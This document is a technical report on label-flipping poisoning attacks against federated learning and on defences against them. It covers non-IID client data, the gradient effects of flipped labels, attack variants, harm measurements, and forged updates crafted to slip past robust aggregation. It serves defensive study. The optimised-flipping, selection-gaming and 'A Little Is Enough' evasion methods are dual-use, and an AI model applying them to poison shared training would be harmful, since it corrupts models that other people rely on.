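# Defending federated learning against label flipping when clients hold different data

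## Federated learning, uneven client data and the attacker

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stay with the people or organisations who hold them. Each participant, or client, trains a copy of the model on its own examples and sends the result to a central server, which combines the results into a shared model. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016) proposed the method at Google in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*. They had phones and tablets in mind, since the photos and typed text on them are useful for training but often too private to upload. By 2021, according to *Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021), Google was using it for next-word prediction in its Gboard keyboard, Apple for speech recognition in Siri, and the bank WeBank for predicting credit risk. Deployments like Gboard's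 are called "cross-device" and have thousands to billions of clients, of which a few take part at a time. "Cross-silo" deployments join at most about a hundred organisations, such as banks or hospitals, all of which take part every time.

The server never receives the training data, so it cannot check them. In a label-flipping attack, a client can relabel its spam messages as legitimate mail, train exactly as instructed, and return a result that pushes the shared model towards the same mistake. A result that differs from everyone else's is not enough to identify the attacker, because honest clients with different data also send different results.

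### One round of training

Training proceeds in rounds. At the start of round $t$ the server holds the global model, in effect a long list of numbers (the parameters) written $w_t$. It picks a random fraction of its clients and sends each of them a copy. Client $k$ then trains that copy on its own $n_k$ examples by stochastic gradient descent: it takes a small batch of examples, computes the gradient of the loss (the direction in which the model's error on the batch grows fastest), moves the parameters a small step the opposite way, and goes on to the next batch. After one or more passes over its data the client has its own parameters, $w_{t+1}^k$, and returns them. The server takes a weighted average:

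$$w_{t+1} = \sum_{k} \frac{n_k}{n}\, w_{t+1}^k$$

Here the sum runs over the clients in the round, and $n$ is the total number of examples they hold. The server broadcasts the average as the new global model to start the next round. McMahan and colleagues named this algorithm Federated Averaging, or FedAvg. "Plain averaging" means the same thing.

Suppose a parameter is 2.0 when the round begins, and three clients with 100, 300 and 600 examples return 2.4, 1.8 and 2.1. Weighting each returned value by the client's share of the examples gives a new value of 0.1 × 2.4 + 0.3 × 1.8 + 0.6 × 2.1 = 2.04. Every client affects the result, but the third has six times the weight of the first.

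A client can also send the change it made, $w_{t+1}^k - w_t$, instead of the new parameters. The server then averages the changes and adds the average to $w_t$, which gives the same result. If the client takes only one step over all its data, the change is the gradient times a negative constant, so many papers use "gradient" and "update" interchangeably. In this report, "update" means whatever the client sends back after local training, in either form.

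Averaging two neural networks does not always give a working network. McMahan and colleagues tested this on MNIST, a collection of 70,000 images of handwritten digits. The average of two models that started from different random parameters performed badly. But when two models started from the same parameters and trained on separate small samples, their average had a much lower loss on the full training set than either model. The broadcast at the start of each round gives clients this common starting point.

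### How client data differ

Client data are IID (independent and identically distributed) when every client's examples come independently from the same distribution, as they would if one large dataset were shuffled and split among the clients. The expected loss on any one client's data then equals the loss over all the data, so honest clients' updates move the model in roughly the same direction. When the data are non-IID, the loss on one client's data can be an arbitrarily bad approximation of the overall loss.

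To say how two clients differ, write $p_k(x,y)$ for the probability that a random example of client $k$ has features $x$ (the pixels of an image, say) and label $y$. It splits into two factors:

$$p_k(x,y) = p_k(x \mid y)\, p_k(y)$$

The factor $p_k(y)$ gives the proportion of each class in client $k$'s data, and $p_k(x \mid y)$ describes what examples of a given class look like on that client. Label skew is a difference in $p_k(y)$ between clients. The survey *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (2019) gives the example of kangaroos, which appear almost only in photographs from Australia or zoos. Its example of a difference in $p_k(x \mid y)$ is parked cars, which have snow on them in winter only in some places. Clients can also hold very different amounts of data, or label the same features differently because their tastes differ. This honest disagreement over labels can look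 much like label flipping in the data.

Most experiments with artificial non-IID data use label skew, which is commonly created in one of two ways. *Honest Score Client Selection Scheme* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2023) treats label skew as the main source of non-IID data. *FL-CLEANER* (2025) gives a practical reason for using it, which is that labels are easy to distribute unevenly, while differences in features or data quality are hard to simulate unless a dataset already comes divided among natural owners.

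The simpler method draws a fixed fraction of each client's data from one or a few favoured classes and the rest evenly from the other classes. Li and colleagues set the fraction at 0.8 or 0.9 and divided MNIST among 20 clients, split into four groups of five, each group with different favoured classes. At a fraction of 1.0, a client has data only from its favoured classes.

The other recipe draws each client's class proportions at random from a Dirichlet distribution, a probability distribution over lists of proportions that add up to one. Hsu, Qi and Brown (2019), in *Measuring the Effects of Non-Identical Data Distribution for Federated Visual Classification*, used it to vary the skew continuously with a single parameter, α. As α grows without limit, all clients have the same proportions, and as it shrinks towards zero, each client holds one class chosen at random. The method is still used,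 for example in *Rethinking LoRA for Data Heterogeneous Federated Learning* (2026), which sets α = 0.5.

The table shows how many examples of each of the ten digits a client with 1,000 examples holds under each recipe. The numbers are illustrative, and the Dirichlet row is one of many plausible draws.

| Client | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
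| IID | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Fraction 0.8, favours 0 and 1 | 400 | 400 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| Fraction 0.8, favours 5 and 8 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 400 | 25 | 25 | 400 | 25 |
| Dirichlet draw | 310 | 4 | 92 | 0 | 228 | 41 | 7 | 165 | 18 | 135 |
| Favours 5 and 8, after flipping 5 to 8 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 0 | 25 | 25 | 800 | 25 |

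The last row is a malicious client. Its label counts are nearly indistinguishable from those of an honest client that favours the digit 8 and holds 800 examples of it. The server receives only the clients' updates, not these counts, but the table helps show why skewed data help an attacker hide. *FL-CLEANER* makes the general point that non-IID data make attackers harder to tell from natural outliers.

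The same α can mean different amounts of heterogeneity in different papers. Hsu and colleagues (2019) multiply α by class proportions that sum to one, so with ten equally common classes each class receives a parameter of α/10. *Rethinking LoRA for Data Heterogeneous Federated Learning* (2026) multiplies α by a vector of ones, so each class receives α itself. An α of 0.5 in the 2026 paper therefore corresponds to an α of 5 in the 2019 notation. In both notations a class makes up 10% of a client's data on average, but at α = 0.5 the standard deviation around that average is about 12 percentage points in the 2026 notation and about 24 in the 2019 notation. The 2026 paper describes its setting as severe heterogeneity, whereas Jebreel, Domingo-Ferrer and colleagues (2022), in *Defending against the Label-flipping Attack in Federated Learning*, call α = 1 mild and keep "extreme" for clients that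 hold a single class each.

Label skew harms training even without an attacker. When McMahan and colleagues gave each of 100 clients examples of mostly two digits, a convolutional network took more than 200 rounds to reach 99% accuracy, compared with about 20 on IID data. On CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 small colour photographs in ten classes, Hsu and colleagues found that FedAvg's accuracy fell to around 35% in their most skewed settings when only five of 100 clients took part in each round. For comparison, they cite an accuracy of 86%, from a TensorFlow tutorial, for training in one place on all the data. So when a defence performs badly on skewed data, the skew rather than the attack may cause part of the lost accuracy.

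Artificial skew may not closely resemble the skew in real client data. In their review of the field, *From Data Heterogeneity to Convergence*, Nguyen, Bettinelli and colleagues (2026) point out that MNIST and CIFAR-10 have balanced classes and are not naturally divided among clients, whereas datasets that come divided by writer or user, such as the handwriting collection FEMNIST, have natural label skew. They also warn that MNIST is so easy that it can make a method look better than it is. Its digits vary little within a class and differ clearly between classes. Much of the research on label flipping still relies on MNIST.

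### The attacker

*Data Poisoning Attacks Against Federated Learning Systems* (Tolpegin, Truex and colleagues, 2020) sets out a threat model that later work on label flipping has largely kept. A minority of the clients, a fraction δ of the total, is malicious. The attacker may have added these clients, taken over honest participants' devices or bribed participants. Each malicious client can alter only the training data on its own device. The attacker chooses a source class and a target class, and every malicious client relabels all its source-class examples as the target class before training. It then follows the protocol exactly. The attack requires no expertise, no knowledge of the model and no tampering with the software.

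The server is honest and applies its aggregation method faithfully, but it is not told which clients are malicious. Some defences assume that it is told how many there are. Li and colleagues make this assumption, and five of their 20 clients relabel the digit 5 as 8.

Three terms for misbehaviour overlap and are worth keeping apart.

Data poisoning corrupts a client's training examples but leaves the training procedure unchanged. Label flipping is one kind of data poisoning, so ordinary training produces the harmful update.

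In model poisoning, the attacker controls what the client transmits and sends a forged update, such as an honest update with its sign reversed. The forged update may be one that no dataset could have produced.

A Byzantine client may send anything, either out of malice or because a machine has failed. The term comes from distributed computing and includes both label flippers and forgers, so a guarantee against Byzantine clients covers both if its other assumptions hold.

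The label flipping described here is a targeted attack because it aims at one class and leaves the others alone. An untargeted version is meant to reduce overall accuracy, and with ten classes it changes every label $y$ to $9 - y$.

Experiments usually assume that a large share of clients is malicious. Tolpegin and colleagues tested shares from 2% to 50%, and Jebreel and colleagues also went up to 50%. Shejwalkar and colleagues object that such shares are far from practice. For a keyboard app with about a billion installations, an attacker would have to control 250 million phones to reach 25%. They put the practical ceiling at about 0.1% of clients for data poisoning and 0.01% for model poisoning, which requires breaking into the device. Their analysis covers untargeted attacks, and the percentages apply to cross-device systems. In a federation of twenty banks, a single corrupt member already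 makes up 5%, although they also argue that contracts and professionally maintained software make forged updates unlikely there.

When labels are skewed, the malicious share of all clients can also understate the attacker's influence. Jebreel and colleagues instead limit the attackers to half of the clients that hold the source class, for IID and mildly skewed data. In their extreme setting, only ten of 100 clients held examples of the source digit, 7. An attacker who corrupted five of those ten would control 5% of all clients but half of those holding 7s.

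### Measuring the harm

Overall accuracy is the share of all test examples that the model classifies correctly. Source-class accuracy, which Tolpegin and colleagues call recall, is the share of source-class test examples that the model classifies correctly. The attack success rate is the share of source-class test examples that the model assigns to the target class. An attacker wants low source-class accuracy and a high attack success rate, and prefers overall accuracy to stay unchanged so that nobody investigates.

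Overall accuracy is a poor alarm for this attack. When the test set contains ten classes in equal numbers, the overall accuracy is the plain average of the ten class accuracies $a_0, \dots, a_9$:

$$A = \tfrac{1}{10}(a_0 + a_1 + \dots + a_9)$$

Suppose a model has 90% accuracy on each of ten equally sized classes, and its accuracy on the source class then drops to zero while the others stay the same. Overall accuracy falls by nine points, to (9 × 90 + 0) / 10 = 81%. Losing one class entirely can lower overall accuracy by at most ten points, or by at most one point if there are a hundred classes.

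In practice, overall accuracy can fall even less. Tolpegin and colleagues had malicious clients relabel dogs as cats in CIFAR-10, with IID data and 50 clients. When 40% of the clients were malicious, accuracy on dogs fell from about 69% to zero, but overall accuracy fell only from 78.3% to 74.4%. The errors on dogs alone should have lowered overall accuracy by nearly seven points. The other nine classes must have offset about three of those points, presumably because a model that no longer predicts "dog" classifies more of the cats correctly.

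The attack success rate can be misleading on its own. Without any attack, the model of Tolpegin and colleagues mistook 200 of the 1,000 dogs in the test set for cats, so a success rate of 20% would not have shown that an attack had any effect. The corresponding count for airplanes mistaken for birds was 16. A low rate can also come from a bad model. In the one-class-per-client setting, Jebreel and colleagues found that one defence mostly kept the success rate at 0% but did poorly on other measures such as overall or source-class accuracy. Attack success rate, overall accuracy and source-class accuracy therefore have to be read together. On skewed data it also helps to have the accuracy of every class, because accuracy on a class that few clients hold can collapse without an attack.

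Defences can act at different points in the round. Client selection decides which clients' updates are aggregated. Robust aggregation replaces the plain average with a rule meant to limit how far a minority of bad updates can move the global model.

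## What flipped labels do to a client's update

False labels affect a client's update only through the gradient of the loss. For the usual classifier, a short calculation gives the exact change in that gradient.

### The gradient at the output layer

The earlier layers of a neural-network classifier turn an example, such as the pixels of an image, into a list of numbers called the feature vector, $h$. The last layer, or output layer, has one row of weights $w_k$ and one bias $b_k$ for each class $k$. It computes a score for each class, called a logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one:

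$$o_k = w_k \cdot h + b_k, \qquad p_k = \frac{e^{o_k}}{\sum_j e^{o_j}}$$

If the example's label is $y$, the cross-entropy loss is $-\log p_y$, which is small when the model gives the label a high probability. Substituting the softmax formula gives

$$L = -o_y + \log \sum_j e^{o_j}$$

The derivative of the second term with respect to $o_k$ is $p_k$. The first term contributes $-1$, but only for the class that is the label. Because $o_k$ depends on $w_k$ through the product $w_k \cdot h$, the gradient for a row of weights is the same number times the feature vector:

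$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial o_k} = \begin{cases} p_k - 1 & \text{if } k = y \\ p_k & \text{otherwise} \end{cases} \qquad\qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial w_k} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial o_k}\, h$$

Training moves the weights against the gradient, so the label's row moves towards the feature vector, and every other row moves away from that vector in proportion to the probability the model wrongly gave its class. The label affects the gradient in no other way, and *Early-Learning Regularization Prevents Memorization of Noisy Labels* (2020) uses this fact in a method for training on unreliable labels.

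The formula is exact for softmax regression, which has only an output layer, so $h$ is the input itself. El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi (2025) point out in *Approaching the Harm of Gradient Attacks While Only Flipping Labels* that the formula also applies to the output layer of a deep network during any single training step, if $h$ stands for the features that the earlier layers currently produce.

### Flipping one label

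Suppose a three-class model gives an example the probabilities (0.7, 0.2, 0.1). The example's true label is class 1, and a malicious client relabels it as class 2.

| Class | Logit gradient, true label | Logit gradient, flipped label | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (source) | −0.3 | 0.7 | 1 |
| 2 (target) | 0.2 | −0.8 | −1 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |

The flip moves the −1 from the source class to the target class. Subtracting the clean gradient from the flipped one cancels the probabilities and leaves (1, −1, 0) for any model, trained or untrained. In the weight gradient, the flip adds $h$ to the source row, subtracts $h$ from the target row, and leaves the third row unchanged.

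If the feature vector is (1, 2), a training step of size 0.1 on the true label raises the logit of class 1 by 0.15 and lowers that of class 2 by 0.10, ignoring the biases. With the flipped label, the same step lowers the logit of class 1 by 0.35 and raises that of class 2 by 0.40. The logit of class 3 falls by 0.05 either way.

The earlier layers change too. The gradient passed back to them is the sum of the rows $w_k$, each multiplied by its logit gradient, so a flip adds the source row minus the target row. In a large network, this effect is hard to see among millions of parameters. Jebreel and colleagues had one client train a network of about 11 million parameters on CIFAR-10 twice, first with correct labels and then with cats relabelled as dogs. They compared the length (Euclidean norm) of the two updates and the angle between them.

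| Part of the update | Length, honest | Length, flipped | Angle between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole update | 351,123 | 351,107 | 0.41° |
| Output layer | 72.94 | 100.23 | 69° |
| Source and target rows | 23.38 | 64.43 | 115° |
| Other output rows | 55.30 | 65.95 | 18° |

As whole vectors, the honest and flipped updates are nearly identical. In the source and target rows, however, the flipped update is almost three times as long as the honest one, and the angle between them is more than 90 degrees. The other rows also differ a little, although the formula predicts no difference there. This is because the formula describes a single step from the same model, and the honest and poisoned copies differ after the first local step.

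### How the gradients change as the model learns

As the model learns to predict the true class, the gradient from a clean label shrinks and the gradient from a flipped label grows. The table gives the length of the logit gradient for an example of class 1 at three stages of training.

| Predicted probabilities | Length, true label | Length, flipped to class 2 |
|---|---|---|
| (0.33, 0.33, 0.33) | 0.82 | 0.82 |
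| (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) | 0.37 | 1.07 |
| (0.98, 0.01, 0.01) | 0.02 | 1.39 |

At the start, the gradients of a clean and a flipped example with respect to the logits have the same length and differ only in direction. By the last row, the flipped example's gradient is more than fifty times as long as the clean one's.

According to *Mitigating Noisy Supervision Using Synthetic Samples with Soft Labels* (2024), training in large networks is usually dominated by correctly labelled examples at first and mislabelled ones later, and the network eventually memorises both. A malicious client that trains for many passes within a round can reach that last stage on its own copy of the model. At the next broadcast, the server replaces that copy with the global model, which the honest clients' updates have moved back towards the true labels.

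This conflict can persist after the global model converges. Suppose that 20% of all source-class examples in the federation carry the target label, and that the model cannot tell these from the clean ones. The total loss on these examples is lowest when the model gives the source class a probability of 0.8 and the target class 0.2. At that point, a clean example has a gradient of −0.2 in the source logit and a flipped example has +0.8. The average is 0.8 × (−0.2) + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0, so training stops, but each group of clients still sends a gradient that opposes the other's. Jebreel and colleagues observed the same pattern in training. With 10% or 30% of clients malicious, the gradients in the source and target rows stayed larger than those in the other rows, both on IID MNIST and on mildly skewed CIFAR-10. Several label-flipping detectors look for this pattern.

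The length of a gradient is a less dependable sign of flipped labels. El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi compared malicious and honest clients on IID data, with every image scaled to unit length, and found that the malicious gradients were on average only 1.0004 to 1.028 times as long as the honest ones. Their learning rate of 0.001 may be part of the reason, since clean and flipped labels produce gradients of similar length while the model still predicts every class with nearly equal probability.

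### Dilution by the rest of the client's data

A client's gradient is the average over all its examples, and only the source-class examples carry false labels. Let $\pi_s$ be the share of the source class in the client's data, and $\bar h_s$ the average feature vector of that class. Flipping all of its source labels changes the client's gradient by

$$+\,\pi_s\, \bar h_s \ \text{ in the source row}, \qquad -\,\pi_s\, \bar h_s \ \text{ in the target row}$$

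When a client with 1,000 examples relabels its 5s as 8s, the factor $\pi_s$ is 0.1 if its data are IID, 0.4 if it holds 400 each of 5s and 8s, and 0.025 if it favours other digits and holds only 25 fives. The same attack thus changes one client's gradient sixteen times as much as another's. This agrees with *Addressing Class Imbalance in Federated Learning* (2020), where the output-layer gradient from each class is proportional to its number of examples, provided that the parameters move little during the pass over the data.

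Plain averaging then dilutes the change a second time. If all clients are the same size and a fraction δ of them is malicious, the averaged gradient shifts by $\delta \pi_s \bar h_s$. If a quarter of the clients are malicious and the data is IID with ten classes, the factor $\delta \pi_s$ is 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.025.

In *Targeted Label-Flipping and Oversampling Attacks on Federated Conditional GANs*, Shah and Ghosh (2026) arrive at the same product for models that generate images of a requested class. They multiply it by the probability that a client flips a given source example, and by a factor $r$ for clients that count each source example $r$ times. With $r = 5$, the oversampling clients undo part of the dilution without holding more data.

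### Why the disturbance has a limit

However a client labels an example, the logit gradient cannot be long. The label's entry is $1 - p_y$ in absolute value, and the other entries add up to $1 - p_y$ as well, so together they come to at most 2. A vector is never longer than the sum of its absolute entries, which gives

$$\lVert \nabla L \rVert \le 2\, \lVert h \rVert$$

Peng, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Mean Aggregator is More Robust than Robust Aggregators under Label Poisoning Attacks*, prove this bound for softmax regression. It holds for any parameters and any labels, on one condition: the attacker leaves the features alone. If every image has unit length, no labelling can produce an example gradient longer than 2. (The exact ceiling is $\sqrt 2$ times the feature length, which the last row of the table of lengths comes close to.)

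It follows that a client's average gradient is at most twice as long as its longest feature vector, even if all its labels are false. When the features are never negative, as with pixel values, Peng and colleagues add a bound that uses the client's average feature vector instead: the average gradient is at most $\sqrt K$ times as long as that vector, where $K$ is the number of classes. From this they conclude that a poisoned client's gradient lies no further from the mean honest gradient than

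$$A \le 2\sqrt K \, \max_w \lVert \bar a_w \rVert$$

where $\bar a_w$ is the average feature vector of client $w$. Their convergence theorems for plain averaging rest on the existence of such a limit $A$.

The proof does not apply to deep networks, because their features depend on weights that change during training, and the gradients of the earlier layers are products of further weights, whose size the softmax formula does not limit. For these models, Peng and colleagues instead measured the distance from the poisoned gradient to the honest mean. They trained a small network on MNIST and a convolutional network on CIFAR-10 with ten clients, one of them malicious, and the distance stayed bounded throughout.

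The bound also applies to a single gradient, but a client that trains locally takes many steps. In softmax regression on unit-length images, a step of size 0.01 moves the weights by at most 0.02, so a hundred steps move them by at most 2. More local data usually means more steps per pass. This probably explains why Shejwalkar and colleagues found, on FEMNIST, that a malicious update grew steadily longer as they gave the client more flipped examples.

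A forged update has no comparable limit. Against plain averaging, Shejwalkar and colleagues' forger multiplies a harmful update by a huge constant such as $10^{20}$, so a single selected client can ruin the global model. They illustrate the difference with the function $\max(x, y)$, whose gradient with respect to either input is always 0 or 1. A client that writes its own update can report a gradient of 7, which no choice of data could produce. El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi describe the same contrast in terms of the gradients each attacker can reach. A client with 100 examples and ten classes can label its data in $10^{100}$ ways, so at a given model it can produce at most that many gradients over its full dataset, whereas a forger can send any vector.

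### Honest clients with similar gradients

An honest client also sends a large gradient in two output rows if it holds many examples of a class that the global model predicts badly, so such a gradient does not prove that a client flipped labels.

Suppose the global model has seen few 8s and mistakes most of them for 5s. For a true 8, it assigns a probability of 0.3 to class 8 and 0.6 to class 5. For a true 5, it assigns 0.9 to class 5 and 0.05 to class 8. It classifies the other digits perfectly, so they contribute nothing to the gradients. The table shows the average logit gradients of three clients with 1,000 examples each.

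| Client | Row 5 | Row 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Honest, IID: 100 fives and 100 eights | +0.05 | −0.07 |
| Honest, 800 eights and no fives | +0.48 | −0.56 |
| Malicious, 400 eights and 400 fives relabelled as 8 | +0.60 | −0.66 |

The values for the two skewed clients have the same signs and similar sizes, and both are about ten times as far from zero as the IID client's. The skewed clients' weight gradients still differ somewhat, because the malicious client multiplies part of its errors by the features of 5s. But a model that confuses two classes tends to give them similar features, which reduces this difference too.

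Two methods from outside research on attacks use such gradients as information. *BACSA* (2024), a way of choosing clients in wireless healthcare networks, uses a client's output layer to infer which classes the client holds, since honest training also biases that layer towards the classes with the most data. *SAFE* (2025), designed for satellites that train a model together, uses the fact that common, easy classes produce smaller output-layer gradients than rare, hard ones. A server that discards every client with large gradients in a few rows may therefore lose the examples most useful for training its model.

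Jebreel and colleagues observed the overlap in experiments where each client held one class. Four of the ten clients that held the digit 7 relabeled their examples as 1. In the source and target rows, their updates formed a cluster right beside that of the honest clients holding 1s, because both groups were raising the probability of class 1. The malicious clients differed only in also lowering the probability of class 7.

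Peng and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about distances. They write ξ for the largest distance between an honest client's gradient and the honest mean. For softmax regression, they prove that if each honest client holds one class that no other honest client holds, ξ is of the same order as the length of the longest average feature vector among the honest clients. Their bound on $A$ is of the same order if honest and malicious clients have features of similar length. In their experiments with one class per client, the measured values of ξ and $A$ were close, so a client's distance from the mean gives little indication of whether it is malicious in that setting.

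### Variants of label flipping

Papers use the name "label flipping" for several different rules. The table shows how each would relabel a picture of the digit 5.

| Variant | Rule | A 5 becomes |
|---|---|---|
| One class pair | Source class becomes target class, the rest stay as they are | 8, if the pair is 5 and 8 |
| Several class pairs | Each source class has its own target, or several with set probabilities | Depends on the pairs |
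| Fixed remapping, reversed | Label $b$ becomes $9 - b$ | 4 |
| Fixed remapping, shifted | Label $b$ becomes $b + 1$, and 9 becomes 0 | 6 |
| Least likely class | The class to which the model gives the lowest probability | Depends on the image and the model |

The targeted attack, which *AntiFLipper* (2025) also defines, flips a single pair of classes and disturbs two output rows. Shah and Ghosh extend it to several pairs with a confusion matrix, whose entries give the probability that an example of one class receives the label of another. The extended attack disturbs the output row of every class involved.

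A fixed remapping changes all the labels. Peng and colleagues use the reversed form, and *Bayesian Robust Aggregation for Federated Learning* (2025) uses the shifted one. Every class is both a source and a target, so each row has one contribution added and another subtracted. In the biases, which do not involve the features, the two cancel exactly on the first step if the client holds all classes in equal numbers, because the remapped data still contain every label equally often. The weights still change, because the average 5 and the average 4 have different features.

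Relabelling an example as its least likely class produces the largest loss and logit gradient that a change of label can. For the example with probabilities (0.7, 0.2, 0.1), flipping to class 3 gives a gradient of length 1.16, compared with 1.07 for class 2. Shejwalkar and colleagues call this variant dynamic and the reversed remapping static. Which variant did more harm depended on the dataset. The attacker needs a model to find the least likely class. In Shejwalkar and colleagues' version, it trains a stand-in for the global model on the data of the clients it controls. Peng and colleagues instead let the malicious client use the current global model, so its false labels can change from round to round.

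El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi go further and choose the labels that most oppose honest training. Let $g_c$ be row $c$ of the gradient that honest data would give. By the output-layer formula, the label $c$ affects a poisoned example's agreement with the honest gradient only through the term $-\,g_c \cdot h$. The attacker therefore picks the class with the largest $g_c \cdot h$ for each example, and flips the examples where this reduces agreement most until a set budget runs out. For softmax regression with plain averaging, they prove that no other choice within the budget opposes the honest gradient more in that step. The attack requires the malicious client to know the model and the honest gradient in every round, which is far more than it needs to know to relabel 5s as 8s.

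## Is label flipping harder to stop than model poisoning?

A model poisoner can send the server any numbers it likes, while a label flipper can send only what training on false labels produces. Label flipping might therefore seem the easier attack to stop. Li and colleagues argue the opposite, and their argument has four steps:

1. A client that relabels 5s as 8s still trains on correct labels for the other digits, so its update lies within the spread of honest updates.
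2. Most defences remove outliers or give them less weight.
3. Flipped updates therefore get through to the global model.
4. The updates that get through do serious harm to the attacked class.

They argue that model poisoning stands out because it scales the parameters directly, whereas label flipping causes only a small disturbance. Their experiments do not compare the two, because every attack strategy they list flips labels. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) point out in *SoK*, a benchmark of 15 attacks and 17 defences, that researchers usually test defences against data poisoning and model poisoning separately.

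### Do flipped updates look honest?

Jebreel and colleagues found that an update trained on flipped labels resembles an honest one overall but differs from it in the output-layer rows for the source and target classes. How similar the two look therefore depends on which parameters the server examines.

It also depends on the honest clients. Li and colleagues tested four defences on MNIST with five malicious clients out of 20:

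- Krum, which keeps the single update closest to its neighbours
- the median of each parameter
- the trimmed mean, which drops the extreme values of each parameter before averaging
- FLTrust, which weights each update by its similarity to one that the server computes on clean data

All four defences worked on IID data. Accuracy on the attacked digit, 5, stayed between 53% and 60%, close to what plain averaging reached without an attack. FLTrust gave the malicious clients less and less weight, and none from round 90 onward. The attack appeared to succeed only on skewed data, where accuracy on 5s was 2% or less under at least three of the four defences.

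Flipped updates are hard to detect mostly because honest clients differ from one another. A flipped update stands out enough to exclude when honest updates are nearly alike, but if they vary widely, many kinds of bad update can fit among them, including the forged ones used in model poisoning.

It is fair to say that the rules Li and colleagues tested look for outliers, but not every defence does. In the classification by Shejwalkar and colleagues, some methods only shorten long updates, and others have clients share predictions on public data instead of parameters. A defence can also look for something more specific than an update's distance from the other updates, such as the disturbance in two output rows.

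### How much harm flipped labels do

Tolpegin and colleagues measured the harm an attack does when there is no defense. They divided CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST (small grey images of clothing in ten classes) evenly among 50 clients. In each of 200 rounds, the server picked five clients, each client trained for one pass over its data, and the server took a plain average of their models. They repeated most experiments ten times and averaged the results.

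The experiments used three pairs of classes for each dataset: one that the model often confused without an attack, one that it rarely confused, and one in between. The table shows the drop in source-class accuracy caused by the attack, in percentage points.

| Source → target | Mistakes without attack, per 1,000 source images | Loss with 30% malicious | Loss with 50% malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
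| Airplane → bird | 16 | 48.3 | 70.5 |
| Automobile → truck | 56 | 36.3 | 54.7 |
| Dog → cat | 200 | 49.5 | 69.2 |
| Trouser → dress | 18 | 40.3 | 42.0 |
| Coat → shirt | 51 | 28.7 | 58.9 |
| Shirt → T-shirt | 118 | 19.9 | 43.4 |

These losses are serious, but causing them takes many malicious clients. When dogs were relabelled as cats, the loss was zero with 2% of clients malicious, 3.2 points with 4%, and 7.9 points with 10%.

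In Tolpegin and colleagues' experiments, the pairs of classes that the model already confused were not reliably the easiest to attack. Airplanes lost about as much accuracy as dogs, although the unattacked model rarely mistook airplanes for birds. These results give little support to Li and colleagues' reason for relabeling 5s as 8s, which was that their model already made that mistake often and so seemed vulnerable to it.

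The results support the idea that an update trained on flipped labels stays mostly correct. With 10% of clients malicious, the source classes in CIFAR-10 lost about six points of accuracy, while the accuracy changes in the eight classes that were neither source nor target added up to at most 0.34 points.

The damage also depends on the dataset. CIFAR-10 was more vulnerable than Fashion-MNIST in these experiments. Li and colleagues base much of their case on MNIST, which Nguyen and colleagues describe as highly sensitive to mislabelled clients, so losses of that size may not occur on other data.

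### What happens when the attackers stop

The harm from label flipping fades quickly once malicious clients stop taking part. When Tolpegin and colleagues allowed the attack only during the first 75 rounds, source-class accuracy fell during those rounds but recovered by the end of training to roughly its level without an attack. A few CIFAR-10 runs needed 50 to 100 extra rounds to recover.

When the attack began at round 75 instead, accuracy on the source class fluctuated with the number of malicious clients in each round. An increase of three or four malicious clients from one round to the next could lower accuracy by 40 to 60 points, and a similar decrease could raise it by as much.

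The final accuracy therefore depended heavily on who took part in the last round:

| Source → target | At least one malicious client in the last round | None |
|---|---|---|
| Airplane → bird | 73.9% | 82.5% |
| Automobile → truck | 77.3% | 89.4% |
| Dog → cat | 57.5% | 73.1% |
| Trouser → dress | 84.3% | 96.3% |
| Coat → shirt | 51.5% | 89.6% |
| Shirt → T-shirt | 49.8% | 73.2% |

The average difference was 12 points on CIFAR-10 and 24 on Fashion-MNIST. If five of 50 clients are malicious and the server picks five at random, there is about a 42% chance that it picks at least one malicious client. An attacker with few clients therefore depends partly on whether the server happens to pick any of them at the end of training.

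An attacker can improve its odds of being selected by being available more often than honest clients. Gboard, for example, trains only on phones that are charging and connected to Wi-Fi, so an attacker can keep its phones plugged in during the day, when most people are using theirs. Tolpegin and colleagues simulated this by raising the probability that each place in a round went to a malicious client. When at least 10% of clients were malicious and that probability was 0.9, the source class could lose more than 20 points on average over the attacked rounds.

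When label-flipping attackers are absent, a model can recover within a few rounds because honest clients keep training it on correct labels. Defenders may not have this advantage against model poisoning. A single forged update, hugely scaled up like that of Shejwalkar and colleagues, stops a model that uses plain averaging from learning anything further. But in a cross-silo federation, every organisation takes part in every round, so a malicious member that flips labels is never absent unless the server excludes it.

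### A forger can imitate a label flipper

In the worst case, model poisoning is at least as hard to stop as label flipping. A model poisoner can relabel its data, train as usual and send the result, so it can carry out any attack that a label flipper with the same clients and data can. A defence that stops every possible forged update from a given group of clients therefore also stops label flipping by that group.

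Li and colleagues' argument can still hold for typical attacks if model poisoners usually send updates that are easy to recognise. Zhang and colleagues describe early attacks of this kind, which send random noise or an honest update with its sign reversed, and note that rules such as Krum and the median can counter them effectively.

Later forgers hide on purpose, and Li and colleagues themselves cite several of these attacks. One of them, "A Little Is Enough", starts from the average honest value of each parameter, $\mu_i$, and its standard deviation across honest clients, $\sigma_i$. The forger keeps its own value between $\mu_i - z\sigma_i$ and $\mu_i + z\sigma_i$. It chooses the largest $z$ for which

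$$\Phi(z) < \frac{n - \lfloor n/2 + 1 \rfloor}{n - f}$$

Here $n$ is the number of clients, $f$ is the number of malicious ones, and $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $z$. With 20 clients, five of them malicious, the right-hand side is 9/15 = 0.6, so $z$ is about 0.25. Each forged value is at most a quarter of a standard deviation from the honest average, closer than most honest values are. This small shift, repeated over many parameters, can still mislead the median and other robust rules. The calculation assumes that honest updates come from the same normal distribution.

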